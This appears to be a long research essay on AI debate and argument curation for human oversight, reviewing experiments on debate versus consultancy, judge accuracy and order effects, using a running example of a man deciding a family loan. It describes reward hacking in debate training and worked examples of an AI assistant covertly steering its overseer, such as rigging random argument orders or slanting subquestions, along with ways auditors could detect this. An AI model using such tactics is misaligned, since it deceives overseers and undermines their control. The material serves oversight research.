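### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth persuasively. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also published in 2018, questions whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

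The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Since a debater could select pixels but not falsify them, the judge's problem was close to Hugh's when a curator tells him only true things.

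In Irving and colleagues' debates about images of digits, the liar had to name its false digit before the debate began. When the liar could instead change its story during the debate, the honest debater won less often, 74.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe that debate works for pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

### Consultancy and the early experiments

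Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Experimenters generally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises the findings of 2023 and 2024 as showing that judges are less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate. In the 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

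The early gains came mostly from questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped in this setting. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that training debaters against themselves also helped. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues got mixed results in 2024 when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

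So part of the early benefit may have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge weigh it. Hugh could benefit in this way, since Arthur has read messages and bank statements that Hugh hasn't. Evidence would help him less in deciding how much loyalty should count, because no hidden text contains the answer.

### People with strong opinions

Two recent experiments tested debate on people who already had a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom agreed with the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both copies could cite sources, and the judge could question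 them. The researchers collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each about 11 minutes long.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

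The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure, with one language model for comparison:

| Study | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | All participants | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
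| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 84.4 → 76.6 |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate did better than consultancy partly because a lone consultant could talk judges out of the right answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who started with the right one still had it at the end only 49% of the time, or 40% among judges with mainstream views. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 23% of all consultancy sessions but only 9% of debates. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

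Debate was better at protecting correct opinions than at changing firm mistaken ones. When people were wrong but at least 70% sure, they ended up right a third of the time after a debate and 42% of the time after a consultancy. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that an opposing advocate makes confident people easier to correct.

The gain in the 2026 experiment is larger but less certain. The debate group began worse than chance and ended slightly better than chance. The percentages imply about 92 people in this group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the difference of about 9 points between their final scores could easily be random. However, the debate group's improvement was statistically significant, and the consultancy group did not improve.

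Combining several people's judgments helped more. Pooling participants' separate answers after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. An AI that answers to one overseer can't easily use this result. It could predict Hugh's verdict many times and take the majority answer, but every prediction would reflect his prejudices.

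### Language models as judges of a debate

Designers who want to train AI systems on millions of debates will need models to do most of the judging. Results for model judges are less consistent than results for human judges.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and abstract visual puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In their consultancy setup, the consultant defended its own solution, because forcing a consultant to defend answers it would reject can make consultancy look worse than it is. They scored judges on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

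Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, by between 7 and 16 points depending on the models and the judge's instructions. It made no difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection for itself. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when there was a critic. It had started to take the critic's word instead. The researchers note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

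Nearly all of debate's effect came from the first objection. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Adding a second consultant was tested only on the programming problems, and it didn't close the gap with debate in the pairing where debate helped. So a judge may gain little from hearing two advocates agree, and one independent critic can be enough.

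Hugh can meet these conditions on factual matters. If the critic says the course is full, he can ring the college. But he can't test whether an objection about loyalty is sound. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to questions that nobody can check by computer. And if Hugh's verdict makes the answer right, it isn't clear what it would mean for the critic to be better than he is at recognising right answers.

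Debate can also make a model judge less accurate. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, it significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold true or false general beliefs about the subject. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes corrected itself, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

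The models had instructions both to keep to a perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so some may have followed only the first half. This is still a problem for Arthur, because if it predicts Hugh's verdict by having a model play someone with Hugh's beliefs, the model may keep a mistake that the real Hugh would have given up. In contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged the COVID-19 claims more accurately (78.5%) than real people did (70.1%). The models' judgments were better, but they didn't faithfully predict what those people would have concluded.

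### What training does to the debaters

The debaters in these experiments had no special training in winning over the judge. Training is a harder test because it is where a system learns the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its solution correct.

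Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its share of correct solutions fell. It had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, much as an Arthur might learn to get high ratings for bad advice. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. A model trained with a computer checking every answer reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

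The stability matters more than the small two-point gain, because on questions without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the critic's objections. In early trials with no word limit, the objections grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

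Rebuttals also helped more here than in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Weakening the judge led the model to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic offset this. A rebuttal may discourage a critic from learning to make false objections even if it adds little to the judgment of a single debate.

### The last word

Even when both debaters get equal time, the order in which they go can affect who wins. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. When the liar could change its claim, the honest player won 81.5% moving second and 67.4% moving first.

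Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proved that speaking second is never a disadvantage in a simple model they call feature debate. The debaters can reveal only true facts, and the judge updates correctly on each one but will hear only a limited number. The second speaker can gain an advantage even though the judge is unbiased, because they can choose a fact in response to the first speaker's, and nobody can answer the final one. If the supporter of the loan mentions the brother's new job, the opponent can end the debate by revealing that the job finishes in June. The supporter may know that the employer usually renews such contracts, but has no turn left to say so.

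In this model, the advantage disappears if the debate is long enough. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each side has N turns, either debater can reveal everything relevant alone, so the judge reaches the truth whoever goes first. A shorter debate can mislead the judge, just as seeing only four of the twelve considerations left Hugh at 50% when all twelve would have taken him to 98%.

Language models also appear to favour the last speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second one in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second speaker had the last word and one more chance to attack, so the experiment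 can't separate a recency effect from the benefit of the extra attack.

The usual remedy is to have both debaters write each round at the same time, seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. Experimenters can then swap the two sides to test for position bias. Carro and colleagues used this format in their later study for that reason. But the format equalises only what the debaters know when they write, and Hugh still has to read one side first.

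### Arguments that nobody can refute

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theoretical result about how much a limited judge can check. Suppose Alice gives a figure for how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. The judge can't count them but can ask Alice how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

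Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the theory assumed he had unlimited computing power to find out. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what can go wrong when he doesn't, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice presents a 100-line budget to show that Hugh's brother can repay the loan. One line contains a mistake that neither debater can find. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, because borrowers like this rarely repay. But if he has to point to the faulty line, he can only guess, with a one in a hundred chance of being right. The judge sees a detailed argument that Bob has failed to refute. Refusing to accept long arguments wouldn't help, because a correct budget might look the same.

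In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial answer. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then challenge a probability she thinks is wrong. If Bob gives each line of the budget a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes in different lines are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%. So he can find every line plausible and still reject the conclusion.

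If each line of the budget were 99.9% likely to be right, the whole budget would be about 90% likely to be right, but few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%. Prover-estimator debate therefore works only for claims that can be broken down in a stable way, so that small errors in judging the parts don't change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two other limits of that method. It guarantees correct results only on average over many questions, and the strategy Bob needs may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. In the paper's own protocol, which handles the same kind of claims, Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one part for further debate.

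In one example, a research claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing an error. Over ten independent attempts, he has about a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single error could leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules would let him win by pointing this out.

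Each paper may need breaking down too. If each item splits into 99 parts, there are 970,299 items three levels down, but Bob has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one per attempt, so 300 attempts would catch a false claim about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that, for claims with a stable breakdown, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks the human judge questions and assumes nothing else about how people judge.

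The theory is of limited use to Hugh because it assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same question, regardless of order or framing, and that everyone agrees beforehand how the answers about the parts determine the answer to the whole. For some research claims, going by whether most of the papers are correct is a workable rule. Hugh has no such rule for combining his brother's past kindness, the unpaid loan and his own savings, and working out how they combine is most of what he has to reflect on.

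### Who picks the question and the answers

Kovařík and Carey list the question and the permitted answers among what a designer controls. "Should Hugh lend his brother £5,000?" and "How should Hugh help his brother?" lead to different debates. Paying the college directly isn't an available answer to the first question, however good the debaters are.

The original rules partly solve this, because the debaters choose their own answers. If one proposes "lend £5,000", the other can win with a better answer, as Bob did with Bali. But most experiments give the debaters two fixed answers, partly because researchers need one right and one wrong answer to measure accuracy.

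Debaters that choose their own sides may both pick the one they expect the judge to favor. Carro and colleagues (2025) let models choose which side of a moral question to defend. When the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with a model's usual opinion, the models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. If both of Hugh's debaters know that he is soft-hearted, both may propose sending the money, and neither would then have a reason to argue for refusing.

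### What neither side gains by saying

A debater raises a consideration if it helps them win. When one debater's gain is the other's loss, anything that shifts Hugh, the judge, will help one of them, so he should hear the strongest points for and against each answer. He is less likely to hear points that affect both answers equally. For example, neither debater gains by telling him that he is too tired to decide tonight, or that his brother will care more about how he says no than about the money.

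The judge won't hear an argument that neither debater thinks of. Training one model to play both sides keeps the debaters' skills equal but gives them the same blind spots. After hearing two advocates disagree vigorously, the judge may reasonably feel that little is missing, and so be less likely to suspect a shared omission than to suspect gaps in a one-sided case.

The rule that a debate follows a single line of argument creates a different problem. Irving and colleagues say that refuting one of an opponent's arguments should be enough, even if the opponent gave several. This keeps debates short, and it makes sense when the whole case depends on every step. But suppose Alice gives three modest reasons for the loan and Bob refutes the weakest. Bob wins under this rule, although the other two reasons might still outweigh everything on his side. Irving and colleagues recognise this difficulty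 for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, and suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated. They add that this needs testing, because people often find such arguments hard to judge.

### Debating questions of value

The experiments that report accuracy all use questions with known answers. The 145 questions in the 2025 study had no known answers, so Carro and colleagues measured which debater persuaded the judge. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each took. The researchers think the judge's prior opinions explain much of this.

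Carro and colleagues had also recorded each model's opinion on every question beforehand, and found that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. They take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge may also have shared many of the debaters' opinions, since companies train language models in similar ways, in which case debaters arguing for their own views were often arguing for the judge's. Another model, GPT-5, compared the arguments without knowing which ones the debaters believed, and rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant.

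If sincerity does help a debater, debate should favour the right answer on factual questions, where a capable model's beliefs are usually a good guide to the truth. On the question of loyalty and savings, it would favour whatever the model happens to think about families. Because the same model argues both sides, its opinion would have this advantage in every debate Hugh judges, even if nobody set out to steer him.

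Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate on moral questions by choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias, then seeing whether adding rounds of debate reduces the bias. This would work for a prejudice that nearly everyone now recognises, but not for the loan, because people disagree about whether Hugh would be showing bias by favouring his brother or by treating him like any other borrower.

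## Who should set the overseer's agenda

In a debate about the loan, the two advocates decide most of what Hugh hears, but somebody else has already chosen the question and set how long they may talk. Any other way of briefing him also depends on choices somebody has already made. The job of curator could go to Hugh himself, an AI, a random draw or an independent body. Whoever does the choosing, a designer could also limit how much reaches Hugh at once.

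| Arrangement | What the curator must already know | Whose bias enters | How steering might show | What Hugh may never hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh asks for arguments | What is worth asking | Hugh's, and his adviser's | A second adviser answers differently | Anything he doesn't think to ask about |
| An AI selects | What matters to the decision | The AI's, from its training | A record of what it left out | Whatever it predicts won't matter |
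| A random draw sets the order | Only the list of arguments | The list-maker's | Some orders come up too often | Anything missing from the list |
| An independent body | Who counts as a fair expert | The body's, and that of whoever appointed it | A second body briefs him differently | Views that nobody on the body holds |
| Small pieces only | How to divide the question | That of whoever divides it | Testers can try every permitted message | The whole case at once |

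All five leave something out. They differ more in whether anyone could find out about steering afterwards.

### Hugh asks for the arguments himself

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes his favourite setting for reflection, which leaves the person reflecting, Hugh, in charge as far as possible. Hugh would go somewhere like a mansion by a lake, with the outside world on pause. A well-intentioned, superintelligent AI adviser would answer his questions and run experiments on simulated copies of him. Hugh would decide what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop. He could even hand the final decision to one of the copies.

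But Hugh can only ask about things he already has some idea of. If he asks about the risks of lending to relatives, he will hear about bad debts and resentment. If he asks how other people have helped a brother back into work, he will hear about courses and second chances. The adviser can answer both truthfully and in full, so the slant comes from the question. Hugh could ask what he has overlooked, but there may be hundreds of things, and the adviser would have to choose among them.

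Gloor doubts that the adviser can be entirely neutral. Nobody can do philosophy without a method, so the adviser must already have views about how to do it, and its choices will affect its guidance and wording. Suppose Hugh asks whether he is still indebted to his brother for a loan. The adviser could begin in different ways without recommending an answer. If it begins with how loans create obligations, Hugh may conclude that he settled the matter when he paid the money back. It could also begin with what makes someone a good brother, which has little to do with repaying loans.

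Hugh may also steer himself by accident. Gloor warns against asking the adviser for arguments that persuade a lot of people, because some arguments work by exploiting how human minds are built. He imagines a story like *Atlas Shrugged* that wins over most of its readers, and a sweet so delicious that people would give up their other values to eat more of it, though the people affected might feel that they had been convinced.

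The setting in which Hugh reflects can influence him. Years alone might make him lonely, but if he invited his brother to stay, he would probably come to sympathise more with his brother's side. With the world on pause, the course never starts, so nobody needs the money urgently, and that urgency may be part of the reason to lend it.

Gloor draws a more general conclusion from this. Hugh has to make these judgments about how to reflect before he starts, and if he is qualified to make them, he may be equally qualified to form some moral convictions straight away. He has a lot of experience deciding what he owes his brother but has never designed experiments on copies of himself. Directing his own reflection could therefore require more expertise than deciding about the loan.

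Hugh could check the adviser by putting the same questions to another. If two companies trained their advisers in similar ways, agreement between the advisers would be weak evidence that they are neutral. Disagreement would show him that the choice of adviser matters, but not which one to trust.

### An AI selects for him

Most people who consult an AI about a contested subject just ask a question and read the answer, so the developer's rules for the assistant act as the policy for which arguments they see and in what order.

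OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Under its 2025 versions, a model should not pursue its own agenda with a user, including by emphasizing points selectively or omitting viewpoints. On contested questions, it should explain the strongest arguments for the significant views and give each view attention in proportion to the evidence for it.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral wording to loaded wording, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. As a test for manipulation, it says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

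Giving views attention in proportion to the evidence for them doesn't help an assistant decide how much loyalty should count. On that question it can only describe several views, and it has to decide which ones are significant. The disclosure test is close to asking whether Hugh would endorse the selection after learning how it worked, but the AI has to apply the test to itself, and the test doesn't detect selection that took place during training.

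Research on persuasion also suggests that a briefing can cover both sides and still be slanted. *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (2000), law professor John Mitchell's article on closing speeches at criminal trials, reviews some of this research. Speakers who mention the other side's arguments and refute them are the most persuasive, followed by those who ignore the arguments, then those who mention them without answering. The experiments used single speakers with no opponent, which resembles an assistant briefing its user more than a trial.

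An assistant that wanted Hugh to lend the money would benefit from including every objection and answering each one. The order of facts within a sentence can also make one seem to answer the other. "He never repaid the last loan, but he was out of work at the time" answers the objection, while "He was out of work at the time, but he never repaid the last loan" gives the same two facts and leaves the objection standing. An auditor could count how many arguments on each side receive a reply. If Arthur answers all the points against the loan and none of the points in favour, the auditor can see the imbalance without judging any of the arguments.

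### Drawing the order by lot

Ordering the arguments at random requires a list of them but no judgment about them. Arthur could run several copies of its model of Hugh, give each a different order, and report how the verdicts split.

In the earlier example with three arguments, Hugh refused if he heard about the unpaid loan first and approved otherwise. If three copies each got an independent random order, all three would reach the same verdict a third of the time, and then nobody would notice that the order mattered. In a counterbalanced design, each argument takes each position equally often. One copy would hear about the unpaid loan first, one second and one last, so the verdicts would always split two to one.

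With 20 arguments, 20 copies are enough to put each argument in each position once. Another 20 copies could hear the same sequences backwards, so that each argument came before every other argument as often as after it. These 40 copies would cover very few of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and they would miss any effect that depends on a particular run of several arguments. They would also show only how Arthur's model of Hugh behaves, and GPT-4o's order effects didn't quite match people's.

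The great advantage of a random order is that an auditor knows what it should look like. Suppose Arthur wants Hugh to refuse. It draws an order and, if the unpaid loan doesn't come first, secretly draws again, up to twice. This raises the chance that the unpaid loan comes first from 33% to 70%. Nobody could detect this from one evening. But if an auditor examined ten such decisions, each with three arguments, and found the most damaging argument first in at least seven, they would have good reason to be suspicious, because honest draws would produce that result only about 2% of the time. It would be simpler to have someone other than Arthur make the draw.

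The choice of arguments has no such benchmark, and Christiano's defender had the same problem. A lottery therefore protects Hugh against a curator who manipulates the order of the arguments, but not against one who chooses which arguments to include.

Counterbalancing also works best with fixed texts, because swapping two live advocates changes some of the content as well as the order. Mitchell points out that he would not give exactly the same closing speech if he spoke second, because he could reply to the first speaker, though he thinks the core of a good lawyer's case would stay the same.

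### How courts fix the order

A trial happens once, so a court can't counterbalance the order of arguments and has to fix it by rule. In American federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecution then rebuts. The rules in England and Wales let the defence speak last.

Mitchell gives two common justifications for the American rule. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so it gets the last chance to persuade the jury. If the prosecutor says something improper in the last speech, the defendant can appeal, whereas the prosecution would have no remedy against a defence lawyer who did the same. At the time he wrote, some states made exceptions. In California, the defence spoke last in the penalty phase of a trial, where neither side has to prove which penalty is right. In Florida, a defendant who offered no testimony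 except his own got the concluding argument.

Mitchell isn't convinced that the burden of proof justifies giving the prosecution the last word, which he considers a valuable advantage. American criminal procedure gives its other formal advantages to the defendant, even though this makes the truth somewhat harder to establish, because it is mainly meant to protect innocent people.

A curator could use the argument about remedies to decide which case Hugh hears last. If he wrongly refuses the loan tonight, he can still send the money next week, provided the course hasn't started, but if he wrongly sends it, he may never get it back. The case against the loan should then go last, because a wrong refusal is easier to correct. The purpose of this ordering is explicit, and Hugh can accept or reject the reasoning beforehand.

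### Experiments on the order of a trial

Laurens Walker, a law professor, and John Thibaut, a social psychologist, ran the best-known experiments on the order of presentation at trial. They published an article on the subject with a colleague, Andreoli, in 1972, and also covered it in their book *Procedural Justice* (1975). Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, describe the book's experiments and criticise some of them.

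In one experiment, researchers first read some participants a set of cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful, to bias them towards guilt. Everyone then heard 50 short statements about a new case, 25 suggesting that the action was lawful and 25 that it was unlawful, with one side's statements before the other's. Half the participants heard everything from a single presenter, and half heard each side from its own advocate. Whichever side came last had more influence. The prior bias led to more guilty verdicts, but its effect was smaller when there were two advocates.

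Another experiment varied which side went first and whether each side's evidence ran from weak to strong or the reverse. Diamond and Zeisel say it supported some of the same conclusions.

People may discount an advocate's claims because they expect bias, but become less critical when they think a presenter is balanced. If so, presenting an AI adviser to Hugh as neutral might leave him less guarded than presenting it as an advocate, and his own prejudices might then influence the verdict more.

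Diamond and Zeisel also question whether the results apply to real courts. The participants were college students, and the single-presenter procedure was nearly a parody of European trials, in which opposing lawyers also take part.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about the order effect. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier research hadn't simulated a courtroom well enough. When Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of witnesses and testimony, the evidence presented first had the advantage.

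Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) describes an experiment that points the other way. Mock jurors said which way they leaned after half the evidence. Those who had seen only the evidence of guilt by then leaned strongly towards conviction, but only 32% of them convicted after hearing the defence evidence, compared with 40% of jurors given a balanced presentation.

How often people give their judgments may explain some of the disagreement. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, who was wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. One group rated the probability of guilt after each of the four pieces of evidence from each side, and their final ratings averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The other group gave ratings only after each side's full set, and the order made no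 reliable difference to their final ratings.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a whole. Their final ratings were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are another reason to ask Hugh for his opinion less often. However, both studies used the same case, and the second was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

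Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the ratings these estimates implied. The people who judged piece by piece gave ratings close to the implied ones at each step, even though they showed the order effect. Fixed estimates would give the same result in any order, so the order probably changed how strong the evidence seemed to them.

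The group that judged whole sets did worse on this measure when the defence came last. Their own estimates implied a rating of 63%, but they gave 50%. So a procedure can remove the order effect and still leave people reasoning inconsistently.

Mitchell reads the older research as showing no general law of primacy or recency. Some experts associate primacy with controversial, interesting and highly familiar issues, and recency with uninteresting and moderately unfamiliar ones. Hugh's loan is familiar, interesting to him and controversial in his family, which would favour whoever argues first. The many small decisions that Arthur makes for him are mostly uninteresting, which would favour whoever argues last. A single fixed order might therefore be wrong for one of these kinds of decision.

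There is also little to gain from letting the advocates choose. *The order of presentation in trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2022) analyses a game in which witnesses can't lie and both sides can call the same witnesses. Neither side ever prefers to go first, and either may prefer to go second. In this game, letting one side choose its position after seeing the available witnesses benefits neither that side nor the judge.

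### Independent bodies

Some public institutions choose both the arguments people hear and their order. In a citizens' assembly, people selected by lot hear evidence on a public question, usually over several days, and then make recommendations. A deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys a random sample of people before and after they read briefing papers, discuss the issue in groups and question experts.

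The organisers usually ask an advisory group that includes people from opposing sides to check the briefing papers and help choose the experts, so nobody has to know which arguments are best. But the organisers do have to know who the opposing sides are, which is easier on a long-debated question than on a new one.

How such a group makes decisions affects which arguments the participants hear. Suppose the group has six members and each objects to one argument in ten, independently of the others. If every member has a veto, only about 53% of the arguments get through. The vetoes remove the most misleading arguments, but probably also the most original ones. If instead any member can insert an argument, every argument gets in, and somebody has to cut the briefing to a readable length.

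The effect of the choice of papers and experts is hard to measure, because an assembly normally meets once and nobody learns what it would have concluded with other speakers. Some indirect evidence comes from a citizens' jury on a disputed road through the Australian rainforest. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that the jurors' views changed more while they were taking in information than during their formal discussions. If that is typical, whoever chooses the information has a great deal of influence.

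A direct test would have different experts brief two randomly selected assemblies on the same question. With 100 people in each, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. In practice, it would need many assemblies, because members of the same assembly influence each other.

The way a body is appointed also affects whether people accept its decisions. In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, each of three features made the participants in a dispute more satisfied: having two lawyers instead of one, having a lawyer on their own side, and choosing that lawyer themselves. Only the first made a difference to observers. Hugh's brother, who has a lot at stake but no say in the verdict, might accept a refusal more readily if he had chosen who put his case.

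No assembly will meet to discuss the £5,000. An independent body could write general rules for briefing people about family loans, such as requiring that Hugh hear about any help the brothers have given each other, but it would know nothing about these two brothers.

### Simulating an assembly

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested a way to reduce the cost in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). He pointed out that AI systems already face questions of value, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke or what to say about abortion, and would later help with more consequential ones, such as which drugs are safe to approve. His subtitle describes the aim as building towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

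In Leike's scheme, groups of people would deliberate on some of these questions, and a language model would learn from the records to simulate such a group. The simulated group could then consider more new questions than any real one could. Aldred (2024) notes in *Long Reflection Reading List* that the proposal didn't necessarily represent OpenAI's views or plans.

A simulated assembly also needs experts. Either the developer picks them and becomes the curator, or the model picks them and an AI is again selecting the arguments, even though the result is presented as an assembly's. A simulation does make the choice easier to test. With ten suitable experts and room for four, a developer could run the simulated assembly with all 210 possible panels. If it reached the same conclusion with 200 of them, the choice of experts would matter little. But this test assumes that simulated citizens respond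 to experts as real ones would, and in the debate experiments, models instructed to hold a false belief sometimes kept it when people would have changed their minds.

In an informal experiment, *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, language models played political factions, including liberals and environmentalists. The prompt for the liberals told the model that its goal was to create content highlighting individual freedoms, equal opportunity and social justice. Whoever wrote the prompts therefore decided which factions existed and what each cared about. A model with these instructions is also closer to an advocate than to a citizen, since it is told to promote a position rather than reach a judgment.

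*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models can't perform some democratic functions even in principle, so they should stay out of formal democratic decisions. One reason to think so is that people can accept a decision partly because they, or others like them, took part in making it. Even an accurate simulation of what they would have said wouldn't mean they had taken part.

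This objection is weaker for Hugh's loan, which is a private matter, but there is a similar problem. If Arthur refuses the loan based on a simulation, it can't truthfully tell Hugh's brother that Hugh considered the loan.

Another use of AI keeps the real participants. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes online platforms that group people by their votes on short statements and show where they agree. These platforms make little use of the reasons people give, which language models could help with. A model that summarises a thousand people's reasons has to choose which to include and how to word them, but the participants can at least read the summary and object.

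### Showing the overseer less at a time

The other arrangements try to choose well from a large supply of arguments. Christiano and Dai have discussed a different approach, in connection with Christiano's IDA scheme, in which the overseer sees only small pieces of a question. The system divides the question, gives each piece to a separate overseer or a separate copy of the same one, and combines the answers.

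The main reason to keep messages short is safety, since a long message gives a manipulator more ways to mislead Hugh. Suppose Arthur may use only 200 approved sentences. If it can send at most two at a time, there are about 40,000 possible messages, and testers could try them all on a model of Hugh. If it can send ten, there are more than 10²², and testers could try only a tiny fraction. Some experimental evidence also supports short messages. AI persuaders lost most of their advantage over human ones when researchers limited the length and speed of their messages.

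Giving each small piece to a new copy of Hugh also prevents the gradual drift that makes a long conversation risky, because no copy has had ten small nudges towards his brother's side. But the nudges can still add up when the answers are combined. Suppose the system divides a question into 101 yes-or-no pieces, each as likely to get a yes as a no, and goes with the majority. If Arthur words every piece so that the chance of a yes rises to 55%, the chance of a yes to the whole question rises from 50% to about 84%, though an auditor who looked at a single piece would see only a slight slant.

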